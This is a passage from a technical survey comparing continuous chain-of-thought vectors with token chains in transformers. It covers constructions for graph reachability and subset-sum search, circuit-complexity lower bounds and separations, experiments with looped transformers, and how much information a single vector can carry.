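If all embeddings are at right angles, the content block and the two buffers each need one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. A graph with $n$ vertices has a vocabulary of $n$ vertex tokens and five markers, so the three blocks take $3(n+5)$ coordinates, which is 36 for the example above and 3,015 for a graph with a thousand vertices. The position takes additional coordinates. Zhu and colleagues note that the blocks could overlap in a smaller space if the embeddings were only nearly at right angles, but they don't prove the theorem for that case.

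The theorem therefore provides a separate transformer for each combination of maximum vertex count and maximum input length, and the same weights work for all graphs within those limits. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation keeps the width fixed, so a comparison between the two results should account for this construction's extra width.

The feed-forward layer uses a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Real transformers use continuous functions, and gradient descent could not train through a jump, since the slope is zero on either side. But using a jump doesn't seem to change what the model can compute. The noise stays well below the threshold and the signal above it, so a steep ramp built from two ordinary units would give the same outputs.

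The threshold in the published proof, $1/(4n)$, is too high for some dense graphs. The proof divides the attention by the number of targets, but the attention is split among edges, and there can be many more edges than targets. Suppose the start and nine other vertices all connect to one another, and one of the nine also connects to an eleventh. In the second pass, 91 edges share the attention, so the eleventh vertex gets a coordinate of about 0.006. This is below the threshold of 0.023, so the layer deletes the vertex. The theorem still holds, because the proof works with a threshold on the order of $1/n^2$ and a larger $\tau$ to keep the noise below it.

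Exactly one of the two candidates must also be reachable, because their coordinates would tie if both or neither were. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up on how training produces such weights, keeps this restriction. Answering the usual yes-or-no reachability question would need a different last step, although the thought already contains the information. The model also doesn't choose when to stop, so someone has to append the answer marker after a set number of thoughts.

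Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer models, which learned a similar search but put more weight on the frontier than on older vertices.

### A set of places, with no record of the routes

The formula for $t_c$ adds up vertices, not whole traces, although Zhu and colleagues describe a continuous thought as a superposition of several search traces, and Xu and Sato likewise write that Coconut explores several traces at once. Suppose that r leads to a and b, and both of these lead to c. The second thought contains c once, with the same weight as every other vertex, so you can't tell from the vector whether the search came through a or through b. A chain of thirty such diamonds has $2^{30}$ routes from one end to the other, more than a billion, but the thought only needs room for its 91 vertices.

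Graph reachability tolerates this loss because the edges out of c are the same however the search got there, so two routes that meet can merge without losing anything the search will need later. The model could still reconstruct a route afterwards, since the earlier thoughts stay in its context. It would start from the answer, look in the previous thought for a vertex with an edge to the answer, and repeat the process from that vertex until it got back to r. This would take extra steps and require the whole sequence of thoughts, not just the last one.

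The model also can't check whether a vertex belongs in a thought that doesn't record routes. If the embedding of e were added to the first thought in the example, the next thought would contain f, and the two candidates would tie. The LessWrong post *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning 1* reports a similar experiment on a trained model. When an unreachable vertex was added to a continuous thought, the search continued from that vertex towards the wrong candidate.

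In other problems, the search can't merge routes just because they reach the same vertex. Suppose the task is to find a path that visits every vertex exactly once. A route at c can move to a only if it hasn't already visited a, so each route needs its own list of visited vertices. A superposition can still work if each combination of a current vertex and a set of visited vertices is a separate state with its own embedding. With 20 vertices, however, there are about 10 million such combinations, and the construction needs a coordinate for each one.

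### When every branch has its own running total

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model has to keep a number for each branch. Given a list of whole numbers, the model must put a plus or a minus in front of each and find the smallest total that is not negative. For 2, 1, 4, the answer is 1, from −2 − 1 + 4. This minimum non-negative sum task amounts to splitting the list into two groups whose totals are as close as possible.

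A search can process one number per step. In the example, the possible totals are 2 and −2 after the first number; 3, 1, −1 and −3 after the second; and eight totals after the third. Gozeten and colleagues represent a total $s$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\omega s, \sin\omega s)$, for some small constant $\omega$. If the vectors for 2 and −2 were added in the same two coordinates, the sines would cancel and leave $(2\cos 2\omega,\,0)$, which points in the same direction as the vector for 0, a total that neither branch has.

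Their construction avoids this by giving every branch its own pair of coordinates. It is a transformer with one layer, and each step goes as follows:

1. Attention fetches the next number $d$ from the list.
2. A part of the feed-forward layer reserved for that step adds $d$ to every total at once, using the identity $\cos\omega(s+d)=\cos\omega s\cos\omega d-\sin\omega s\sin\omega d$ and the matching one for the sine.
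3. The same part subtracts $d$ from every total and writes the results into the next empty block, so the number of occupied pairs doubles.

When the list ends, another part of the layer discards every pair with a negative sine, because its total is negative. It then picks the remaining pair with the largest cosine, which has the smallest total. This only works if $\omega$ is small enough to keep all the angles within a quarter turn of zero.

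The number of steps grows linearly with the length of the list, but the vector's width grows exponentially. A list of $n$ numbers takes $2^{n+1}+n+2$ coordinates, which is 21 for three numbers, 2,060 for ten and more than two billion for thirty. The theorem therefore shortens the search only by making the vector grow as fast as the search space.

Much of that width can be unnecessary. For the list 1, 2, 3, both 1 + 2 − 3 and −1 − 2 + 3 give 0, and the construction stores this total twice. *MUX* (2026), a method that trains models to reason with several tokens merged into one, describes this task as a search over a graph in which each vertex is a step paired with a running total. Branches with equal totals then merge, as routes do in graph reachability. Thirty numbers between 1 and 100 have more than a billion sign patterns, but their totals all lie between −3,000 and 3,000, so a vector never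 has to hold more than 6,001 states.

Merging stops helping when the numbers get large. In the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every sign pattern gives a different total, and no known algorithm solves the task in polynomial time for numbers of that size. The amount of computation needed depends on how many different values a branch's private information can take. If there are few, the search behaves like reachability on a somewhat larger graph.

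### How wide the trained models had to be

The vectors in Gozeten and colleagues' construction fill coordinates that the embedding of an ordinary number leaves empty, so they are not soft tokens like the ones their trained models use. The theorem and the experiments are therefore about slightly different systems.

The training data were mostly lists of four numbers from 1 to 9, and the models were small versions of GPT-2, trained from scratch. The vocabulary had a token for each possible total. At every intermediate step, the training target was a mixture of the totals along $B$ chosen sign patterns. With $B=16$ the target included all the patterns, and with $B=1$ it was only the total along the correct pattern, which makes the model an ordinary discrete chain of thought. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models, averaged over five runs.

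| Width | $B=1$ | $B=4$ | $B=8$ | $B=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.48% | 64.20% | 67.42% | 55.27% |
| 24 | 70.43% | 88.31% | 95.81% | 96.56% |
| 32 | 84.92% | 99.04% | 99.08% | 98.94% |

At width 16, a model that had to track every branch did no better than one that followed a single branch, and eight patterns were the best compromise. At width 32, four patterns were already enough. The construction needs 38 coordinates for four numbers, so the trained models found a more compact encoding, but they make occasional errors. These lists are too short to show how fast the necessary width grows.

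Gozeten and colleagues also checked whether a trained model tracks several totals at once. They measured the entropy of its output at each step, which indicates how many tokens it spreads its probability over. For a model with one layer and width 32, the first three values correspond to an even spread over 2.0, 3.9 and 7.1 totals, close to the expected 2, 4 and 8. Some totals coincide, which explains part of the shortfall at the third step. The model then puts almost all its probability on a single token for the answer. Because the training targets prescribed this pattern step by step, the measurement confirms that the vectors can hold this pattern, but it is not evidence that a model would discover the search without those targets.

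To explain the effect of width, Gozeten and colleagues prove a lower bound. Suppose that a thought must hold any $B$ out of $v$ possible states, and that a decoder must still read them correctly after somebody shifts the vector by a distance of up to $\delta$. Around each possible thought there is then a ball of radius $\delta$ that no other ball may overlap. All the balls lie inside a larger one of radius $1+\delta$, so comparing volumes in $d$ dimensions gives

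$$\binom{v}{B} \le \Big(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\Big)^{d}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d \ge \frac{B\log(v/B)}{\log(2/\delta)}$$

for $\delta\le 1$ and $v$ much larger than $B$. Gozeten and colleagues see the results in the table as in line with this bound. That is true of the direction, but the numbers are far apart. Four numbers up to 9 allow 73 totals, of which a model has to hold eight at the third step. For $\delta = 0.1$, the bound asks for about six coordinates, whereas the models needed around 24. The bound rules out very narrow models and leaves open how wide a working one has to be.

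### Against chains of tokens

At width 32, the soft-token model solved 98.94% of the lists, compared with 92.58% for Coconut, 84.92% for a discrete chain and 68.35% for a model with no chain. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask which of two candidates is reachable, the figures in the same order were 93.37%, 90.03%, 68.50% and 54.91%. The results for ProntoQA, a similar set with yes-or-no questions, are difficult to use because Gozeten and colleagues report 98.01% in one table and 75.36% in another for what appears to be the same kind of soft-token model.

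The discrete chain in this comparison is unusually hard to produce because the model has to solve the problem before it writes anything. For the list 2, 1, 4, the first token must be −2, which is the right choice only because of the numbers that come later. A model could instead write down every total it reaches, which takes 30 tokens for a list of four numbers, and look for the smallest at the end. The experiments support the claim that vectors need fewer steps on this task, but they don't test whether this longer token chain would do equally well.

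A discrete model can also make up for its errors by sampling several chains. Gozeten and colleagues sampled up to 14 chains per list and counted a list as solved if any chain was right. With enough samples, the discrete model solved nearly as many lists as the soft-token model did in one attempt.

One theorem shows that a chain of soft tokens can compute in one run the exact distribution of answers that one would get from sampling infinitely many token chains. It assumes that the next output depends only on the latest token and the input, and that the model treats a mixture of tokens as separate branches, so that its output for the mixture is the weighted average of its outputs for each token alone. In an intermediate method, the model samples $K$ tokens at each step and feeds back their average. The expected squared error of one such chain is at most $2-1/K$ times that of $K$ independent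 token chains.

Gozeten and colleagues say that their assumption holds for the minimum non-negative sum task, but it fails at the last step. After two steps on the list 2, 1, 4, the totals are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The smallest non-negative sums reachable from these totals are 1, 3, 5 and 7, respectively, so a model that averaged over the branches would give each sum a probability of one quarter. The correct output is 1 with certainty, and finding it requires comparing the branches. The theorem describes how a mixture spreads through the search, but the advantage on this task also comes from having all the totals available together at the end.

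Averaging $K$ sampled tokens makes the chain random, which allows reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct final answers. Gozeten and colleagues applied this training to a discrete model with one layer and width 24, raising its accuracy from 39.76% to 52.60% with $K=3$, but only to about 49% with $K=1$ or $K=6$. On ProsQA with $K=12$, the discrete model's accuracy rose from 68.50% to 72.76% and the soft-token model's from 93.37% to 94.21%. A variant that randomly perturbs the mixing weights raised another soft-token model's accuracy on the sum task from 87.84% to 90.75%.

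They also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B. With a limit of 160 tokens per response, it scored 41.3%, compared with 37.0% for discrete training. With a limit of 96 tokens, the scores were 27.1% and 27.2%. These figures come from single runs, so the differences may be partly luck.

### Satisfiability and its $2^n$ assignments

The hardest case for superposition is a problem whose branches never merge, and the standard example is satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs with $n$ variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. A search can fix one variable per thought, but each branch has to remember all its choices because a later part of the formula may refer to any earlier variable.

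To keep the branches of a search apart in a summed vector, the model needs an embedding for each complete assignment, which means more than a billion embeddings for 30 true-or-false variables. Storing the choices separately, with one embedding for "x is true", one for "x is false" and so on, would save a lot of width, but the sum would not show which choices belong to the same branch. Suppose that one branch has set x and y to true and another has set both to false. The sum contains all four embeddings, and it is the same if one branch has x true and y false and the other has the reverse. If a formula requires x and y to be equal, both branches satisfy it in the first case and neither does in the second.

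A vector needs fewer coordinates to hold only some of the assignments, but it still needs many. Under Gozeten and colleagues' bound, a vector that can hold any set of 1,000 of the $2^{30}$ assignments needs at least 4,600 coordinates if $\delta=0.1$. A search that drops the rest may drop the only assignment that makes the formula true.

These counts apply to vectors that list assignments explicitly, and a cleverer encoding could be much smaller. For example, the formula fits in the prompt and determines which assignments satisfy it, but the answer is hard to extract from it. If the width is polynomial in $n$, the precision is logarithmic and the chain has polynomially many thoughts, an ordinary computer that has the weights can simulate the chain in polynomial time. Satisfiability is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a chain of this kind that solved it would place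 all of those problems in P/poly, which few complexity theorists think is possible.

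## When few steps are allowed: circuit depth against circuit size

On a graph with a thousand vertices and a diameter of ten, Zhu and colleagues' construction takes ten continuous thoughts, while the figure they quote for tokens, on the order of $n^2$, comes to about a million. Both numbers are upper bounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that $n^2$ tokens are enough, but a better algorithm might need far fewer. Showing that tokens need more steps than continuous thoughts requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every token chain below a certain length fails on some graph. Zhu and colleagues list this as future work.

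Such a proof would be hard to find for log-precision transformers. With polynomial width, they can solve every problem in TC⁰ without a chain, so a proof that they need even one chain-of-thought token to solve reachability would also prove that reachability lies outside TC⁰, which is an open problem. If reachability lies outside TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, a logarithmic number of tokens is not enough, because Li and colleagues proved that transformers with chains of that length can solve only problems in TC⁰.

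*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) considers another way to derive a lower bound on chain length, using running time. One pass over a text of length $n$ takes about $n^2$ operations, so if every algorithm for a problem needs at least $t(n)$ operations, a chain for it needs at least about $t(n)/n^2$ tokens. This gives no useful bound for reachability, because proven lower bounds on running time for such problems rarely go beyond linear. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds in models with more restricted attention.

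### Attention to one position at a time

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers with unique hard attention, where each attention head copies from the single position with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties. The paper places few other limits on the model. The feed-forward layers may compute any function, width and precision are unlimited, and each input length may have its own model, as long as the number of layers and heads stays the same.

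The proof depends on how many input bits one must fix to determine the answer. For the AND of $n$ bits, fixing one bit to 0 is enough. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, requires fixing every bit, because any bit left free can still flip the answer. Amiri and colleagues prove that if a problem can be solved with a chain that grows more slowly than its input, then, as with AND, one can determine the answer on long inputs while leaving, say, 99% of the positions free.

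They do this in two stages. First, they fix a small share of the input symbols so that every vector in the network depends on at most $c$ of the remaining ones, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. This is possible because well-chosen symbols make the heads attend to them instead of to other positions. Then they go through the chain token by token and fix up to $c$ more symbols for each head in each layer, which determines where that head attends. With $H$ heads, $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, the second stage fixes at most $cHLT$ symbols. If $T$ is small compared with $n$, most of the input is still free, but changing it no longer affects the chain. Flipping any free bit changes the parity, so a chain for parity needs a number of tokens proportional to $n$. A model can compute parity with that many tokens by writing down the running parity after each bit.

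The result carries over to reachability because a graph can encode a string of bits. In one encoding, each place in the string has two vertices, "even so far" and "odd so far". If the next bit is 0, edges lead from even to even and from odd to odd. If it is 1, they lead from even to odd and from odd to even. A path that starts at "even" then ends at the final "even" vertex if the string has an even number of 1s, and at the final "odd" vertex otherwise.

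Amiri and colleagues prove that reachability needs on the order of $|E|\log|V|$ tokens, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of vertices. Their proof uses a family of acyclic graphs that encode parity. The logarithm appears because they write each vertex as a binary number with $\log|V|$ digits, so the bound is proportional to the length of the input. A breadth-first search written out in tokens needs no more than this, so the bound is tight. They also trained transformers on random acyclic graphs with 5 to 35 vertices. Models with chains of this length had perfect accuracy, while models without a chain did no better than guessing on all but the smallest graphs.

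This bound doesn't separate tokens from vectors. In the encoding above, the distance from the start to the final vertices equals the length of the string, so Zhu and colleagues' construction would also need one thought per bit. More importantly, the bound applies to continuous thoughts as well. Amiri and colleagues let the vocabulary grow without limit as inputs get longer. For any one input length there are finitely many inputs, and hence finitely many possible thoughts, so each thought could have its own token. A continuous chain with hard attention is then a token chain with a huge vocabulary, and it needs just as many steps. Both are limited by how little each head reads. Zhu and colleagues' construction avoids this limit because softmax lets one thought average over many edges at once.

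### A limit on what each token can draw on

Tomlinson and colleagues use the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, which limits how much information can flow into each new token. It splits the text so far into a prefix and a suffix at an arbitrary point. The next token can depend on the whole suffix, but on only two things from the prefix: a summary of at most $a$ bits, computed from the prefix alone, and at most $b$ tokens, chosen based on the suffix. Both $a$ and $b$ stay constant as the input grows. Within these limits, each side can compute anything, but the result must be correct for every split.

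In this model, they prove that reachability on a graph with $m$ edges needs on the order of $m$ tokens. Here each edge is a single token, so there is no logarithm. The proof builds a pair of graphs that the model can't tell apart:

1. Write down more than $2^a$ different prefixes. There are only $2^a$ possible summaries, so two of the prefixes must have the same one.
2. Give all the prefixes some edges in common, placed so that the $b$ tokens the model attends to are always among them.
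3. Add a suffix that makes the answer "yes" after one of the two prefixes and "no" after the other.

The model then has identical information about both graphs, so it must write the same next token for each. Earlier work used this argument for a single token. Tomlinson and colleagues add enough common edges to extend it to the whole chain, so the model writes the same reasoning and answer for both graphs and gets one of them wrong.

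They also show that a graph search with on the order of $n^2$ tokens is enough, but they had to tighten the model to show this. In the original version, a chain can first copy out the whole input. Wherever the cut falls after that, one side contains a complete copy, and since each side has unlimited computing power, it can solve any problem, including undecidable ones. The tighter version requires that the model could have built the summary under the same limits. The lower bound holds in both versions.

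How these results compare with $n^2$ depends on the number of edges, $m$. In a dense graph, $m$ is on the order of $n^2$, so Tomlinson and colleagues' lower bound matches their upper bound, and the $n^2$ that Zhu and colleagues quote is the best possible in that model. Amiri and colleagues' formula gives $n^2\log n$ for a dense graph, which is larger only because their input consists of binary digits. In a sparse graph, $m$ is closer to $n$. With 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges, $|E|\log_2|V|$ is about 20,000, whereas $n^2$ is a million. So under hard attention, the usual figure of $n^2$ tokens is about fifty times too high for this graph, ignoring constant factors. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether roughly $m+n$ tokens suffice in their model.

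The gap can disappear if the graph doesn't branch. Tomlinson and colleagues also study pointer chasing, in which every vertex points to exactly one other and the model must follow $\kappa$ pointers from a given start. A token chain does this in $\kappa$ tokens, as many steps as a breadth-first search in continuous thoughts would take.

Different problems are hard in the two models. Parity needs a chain of linear length under hard attention but no chain in the BAPO model, where one bit is enough to summarise any prefix. Deciding whether most of the bits are 1s needs a chain of linear length in the BAPO model. Log-precision transformers can solve both problems without a chain, the cond by averaging in one pass, so neither bound applies to the transformers for which Merrill and Sabharwal proved the $n^2$ figure. Amiri and colleagues defend hard attention by pointing out that trained language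 models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions, and that transformers usually fail to learn parity on long strings without a chain. They leave open whether some other form of attention allows much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on graphs with up to 101 vertices and at most three times as many edges. With reasoning on, its accuracy was close to perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. The growth in tokens fits the lower bound, but the model may use more tokens than it needs. In another test, they turned off internal reasoning and asked for a visible chain with a fixed number of words. Chains of 50 or 100 words were too short for the larger graphs, but 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at 101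 vertices, so GPT-5.2 seems to use many more tokens than necessary.

### Node by node or layer by layer

Xu and Sato compare tokens and vectors on any problem that a computation graph can express. A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles in which some nodes hold the input symbols and every other node applies a function to the values of earlier nodes. A circuit is the special case in which every function is a logic gate. For both, size is the number of nodes and depth is the length of the longest path.

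For example, a graph that combines eight permutations of five objects in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, has seven product nodes and a depth of three.

A token chain can evaluate such a graph in a number of steps proportional to its size. Li and colleagues' method writes one gate per token. The construction extends this method to nodes that compute other functions, using one attention head for each input. The seven products in the example take seven tokens.

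A continuous chain needs only a number of steps proportional to the depth. Each thought has a separate block of coordinates for every node in the graph, and the chain works as follows:

1. In the first pass, each position in the prompt puts its symbol into a block of its own and leaves the other blocks empty. Attention averages these vectors, and multiplying by $n$ turns the average into a sum, so the first thought contains the whole input.
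2. In every later pass, attention has nothing left to do. The feed-forward layers contain a small network for each node, and all of these networks run at once. A flag next to each value records whether the node's inputs are ready, so each pass fills in one more layer of the graph.
3. When the graph is complete, the position embedding selects the block that holds the answer.

In the example, the second thought contains the first four products, the third contains the next two, and the fourth contains the last one. If the answer has several symbols, the continuous chain takes one more step for each, but a looped transformer can output all of them at once from different positions.

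Xu and Sato's continuous thought thus resembles the complete memory of a parallel computer more than a superposition of search states. It is also very wide. With 64 permutations, the graph has 127 nodes, and each needs 120 coordinates for the possible values and one for the flag, for a total of more than 15,000. Xu and Sato acknowledge that gathering the input in one place is an unusual way to use a transformer, and note that spreading the work over many positions can reduce the width.

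### Choosing a different graph for each model

The size theorem is an upper bound, like Merrill and Sabharwal's figure for reachability. It gives one way to evaluate a particular graph with tokens, but many graphs can solve the same problem, and the best graph for tokens is often not the best for vectors.

Reachability is a good example. Suppose a table records, for every pair of vertices $(u,v)$, whether a path of at most $\ell$ edges leads from $u$ to $v$. To get the table for $2\ell$ edges, the circuit checks for every pair whether some vertex $w$ can be reached from $u$ in at most $\ell$ edges and can reach $v$ in at most $\ell$ more. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover every path in a graph with 1,000 vertices. A round takes two layers, one of AND gates and one of OR gates. A continuous chain using this method therefore needs about twenty thoughts, even if the vertices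 form a single line, where the breadth-first construction needs 999.

Saving these steps requires a much wider vector. Each round uses a billion AND gates, one for every choice of $u$, $v$ and $w$. Ten rounds use about ten billion, and Xu and Sato's construction stores them all in one vector, with several coordinates for each gate. Zhu and colleagues' construction uses 3,015 coordinates for the content and buffers of a graph this size. Both chains use continuous thoughts, so the number of steps depends heavily on the width.

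A token chain would need about ten billion steps to evaluate the same graph node by node, but it doesn't need to, because it can run an ordinary graph search instead. A fair comparison uses the shallowest graph of reasonable size for the vectors and the smallest graph for the tokens. Even this understates what tokens can do if the model has polynomial width, because one pass can then evaluate a whole TC⁰ circuit rather than a single gate.

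### Thoughts, tokens and TC$^k$

The constructions show what is possible, but a separation also needs a proof that tokens fall short. Xu and Sato prove this for chains whose length is a power of the logarithm of $n$. Both kinds of model have log-precision and polynomial width, and both may use a separate model for each input length. The argument has four steps:

1. Continuous thoughts can do everything in TC$^k$. A TC$^k$ circuit has polynomially many gates and a depth on the order of $\log^k n$. It is a computation graph, and a small feed-forward network can compute a majority gate with log-precision. By the depth theorem, on the order of $\log^k n$ thoughts evaluate the circuit, and the width stays polynomial because the number of gates is.
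2. They can do nothing more. One pass of the transformer is itself a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. The thought it produces has polynomially many bits, and the circuit for the next pass can take all of them as inputs. Stacking $\log^k n$ passes gives a circuit of polynomial size and depth on the order of $\log^k n$, which is a TC$^k$ circuit.
3. A run of $\log n$ tokens is worth only a constant depth. This is Li and colleagues' result, which relies on a circuit that tests every possible run in parallel.
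4. A chain of $\log^k n$ tokens consists of $\log^{k-1} n$ runs of this kind. Each run takes the text so far as its input and adds its own tokens. Stacking the circuits for the runs gives a depth on the order of $\log^{k-1} n$, so the chain stays inside TC$^{k-1}$.

Steps 1 and 2 together mean that $\log^k n$ continuous thoughts solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$. Step 4 gives only an upper limit for tokens, which may not be able to solve every problem in TC$^{k-1}$.

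For an input of 1,024 symbols, $\log_2 n$ is 10, so a chain of $\log_2^2 n$ tokens has 100 tokens and splits into ten runs of ten. With a vocabulary of two tokens, each run has 1,024 possible continuations, few enough for a circuit to test them all. Leaving constant factors aside, a chain of $\log^k n$ tokens can therefore do no more than a chain of $\log^{k-1} n$ thoughts. A circuit can't test thoughts of polynomial width in the same way because they have too many possible values.

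The separation is strict only if TC$^{k-1}$ and TC$^k$ are different classes, which nobody has proved for any $k$. This assumption gets stronger as $k$ grows, because if TC$^{k-1}$ equals TC$^k$ for some $k$, all the higher classes equal TC$^{k-1}$ too. The case $k=1$, which compares continuous and discrete chains of logarithmic length, therefore needs the weakest assumption.

The vectors don't need log-precision. With a constant number of bits per coordinate, $\log^k n$ thoughts solve exactly the problems in AC$^k$, whose circuits have the same depth but no majority gates. This class contains NC$^k$, whose gates take at most two inputs. So if NC$^k$ contains a problem outside TC$^{k-1}$, these constant-precision thoughts can solve it, but the same number of tokens from a model with log-precision can't.

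Combining $n$ permutations of five objects shows how large a gap the theorem gives. A logarithmic number of thoughts is enough, but a logarithmic number of tokens is not unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. A linear number of tokens is enough, and the theorem leaves the range in between open. A chain of $\log^2 n$ tokens might solve the problem, because the upper bound for that length is TC¹, which contains it. Amiri and colleagues prove that tokens need a linear chain here, but only under hard attention, where the bound also applies to vectors.

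### What polynomial width and separate models mean

Xu and Sato give both the token model and the continuous model polynomial width, but the token model can use it only within a single pass. It ends each pass by choosing one token, which carries a fixed number of bits, and the next step has to recompute anything else it needs from the text. A continuous chain passes the whole vector to the next step. The equality with TC$^k$ requires this because later layers of a circuit may depend on the values of polynomially many gates.

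The theorem is about a series of models that get wider as the inputs get longer, but a trained model has a fixed width. If the width doesn't grow, a log-precision thought carries only on the order of $\log n$ bits. Step 1 then fails because the thought can't hold a whole layer of gates.

The models' weights, as well as their width, vary with input length, because the feed-forward layers have a circuit for a particular length built into them. Xu and Sato's theorem therefore guarantees one suitable model for inputs of 1,000 symbols and another for inputs of 1,001, but it doesn't guarantee a procedure for producing them. The comparison is still fair because token models can also vary with input length, but the theorem doesn't establish whether one continuous model would work at every length.

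The theorem is about chains that are very short compared with their input. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2^2 n$ is only about 400. But when both models may take any polynomial number of steps, they can solve the same problems.

### Permutations, graphs, arithmetic and strings

Xu and Sato tested the difference in the number of steps on four tasks that a parallel computer can do quickly. For the vector side they trained looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. All the models had a width of 256 and one or two layers. The tasks were:

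- combining 64 permutations;
- deciding whether a path connects two vertices in a graph with 32 vertices;
- evaluating an arithmetic expression in which only the remainder after division by 3 counts;
- finding the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

The models with token chains learned from the written-out steps of a standard algorithm. For permutations, this was the running product, and for graphs, a breadth-first search. For arithmetic, the chain listed the expression that remained after each operation, and for edit distance, it listed the rows of a table in order. The lengths of the arithmetic and edit-distance chains are proportional to the square of the input length.

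Xu and Sato shortened the chains in two ways. They either kept only evenly spaced steps from the full chain, or trained on the full chain first and then removed tokens a few at a time so that the model could learn to do the missing computation internally. The table gives the better of the two results as a percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | Permutations | Connectivity | Arithmetic | Edit distance |
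|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 tokens | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 tokens | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 tokens | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 tokens | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models generally needed far fewer steps for similar accuracy. On arithmetic, four loops did better than 64 tokens, even though the looped model had inputs of size 32 and the token model only 16. The result for edit distance is less clear, because 64 tokens gave higher accuracy than eight loops but on shorter strings, again 16 against 32. Xu and Sato also varied the input size for arithmetic and connectivity, and found that the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically with it.

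The permutation results are the clearest because the models either solved the task or failed completely. An accuracy of 0.8% matches random guessing among 120 permutations. The looped model failed with four loops and succeeded with six, which is also the number of rounds needed to combine 64 permutations in pairs. This could be a coincidence, because the model has two layers, so four loops make eight passes through a layer, which would be enough if each layer could do one round.

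The shortest chain that worked also depended on the training method. With evenly spaced steps, the token model failed at 32 tokens and needed all 64. With gradual removal, it needed only 32, or two permutations per token. Similarly, the parity models trained by Amiri and colleagues still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but not when the gaps were much larger. Trained token models can apparently shorten a chain by a small constant factor, which their lower bound allows.

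The connectivity scores are harder to interpret. Xu and Sato describe the task as reachability in directed graphs, but according to their appendix, the graphs they generated were undirected, which makes the problem easier in theory because it lies in L. The graphs were also sparse and random. Each vertex had about 1.7 edges on average, a number Xu and Sato chose so that about half of the pairs would be connected. Around 18% of the vertices in such a graph have no edges, so a model that answers "connected" unless one of the two vertices has no edges would be right about 83% of the time. The scores of about 81% for two loops and for 8 or 16 tokens could therefore be reached without any search, and only the improvement beyond that is evidence of search.

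The experiments also changed more than the number of steps. Three of the four looped models trained on small inputs before larger ones, and for arithmetic and edit distance Xu and Sato stabilized training with a variant that adjusts the computation at each loop. They define looped transformers with attention in both directions, whereas tokens in a chain can attend only to earlier tokens. Because they shortened the token chains artificially, a low score may mean that training failed to compress the algorithm, not that no short chain exists.

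The width of 256 is also far below what the proof for continuous thoughts would need. For 64 permutations, the proof's construction uses a single vector with more than 15,000 coordinates. The looped model has 64 positions of 256 coordinates each, about 16,000 in total, and updates all of them in every loop, while Coconut adds only one vector of 256 coordinates per step. The results support the idea that parallel computation saves steps, but they don't show that a trained Coconut model could save as many.

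## How much a vector holds: width, precision and the cost of copying it into tokens

Xu and Sato's limit on short token chains depends on how little information each token carries. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A continuous thought, stored as a vector of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each, carries at most $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits. The vector's maximum capacity is therefore about 3,900 times that of a token.

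Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for whole chains in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A chain of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ carries at most $N\log_2|V|$ bits, and a chain of $T$ vectors with $d$ coordinates carries at most $T\,d\,B$ bits, where $B$ is the number of bits per coordinate that survive rounding and noise. The number format alone does not determine $B$. A token chain usually carries less than its limit, because grammar and meaning make most words partly predictable.

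### What a model can read from one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from a single input vector. They froze the model, put one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector's coordinates until the model predicted the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, recovered passages of up to 1,568 tokens. A passage counted as recovered if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before them.

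A language model can predict much of an ordinary text without help, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. It removed about 4,900 bits for passages from books, 4,800 for fan fiction published after the model's release, and 4,500 for random words. These figures are so close that the limit seems to come from the model and its vector rather than the text. They are about 7% of the nominal 65,536 bits, or a little over one bit per coordinate. Fewer than 300 tokens could carry as much information if each used its full 17 bits (Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens). The vector replaced five times as many tokens because each token of ordinary text carried only about three bits that the model could not predict.

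These vectors came from a separate optimisation for each text, whereas a model has to write a continuous thought in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues report that when a model does the compressing, it can usually fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. The model in their experiment also only had to repeat the text, but a continuous thought has to be usable in the next pass's computation.

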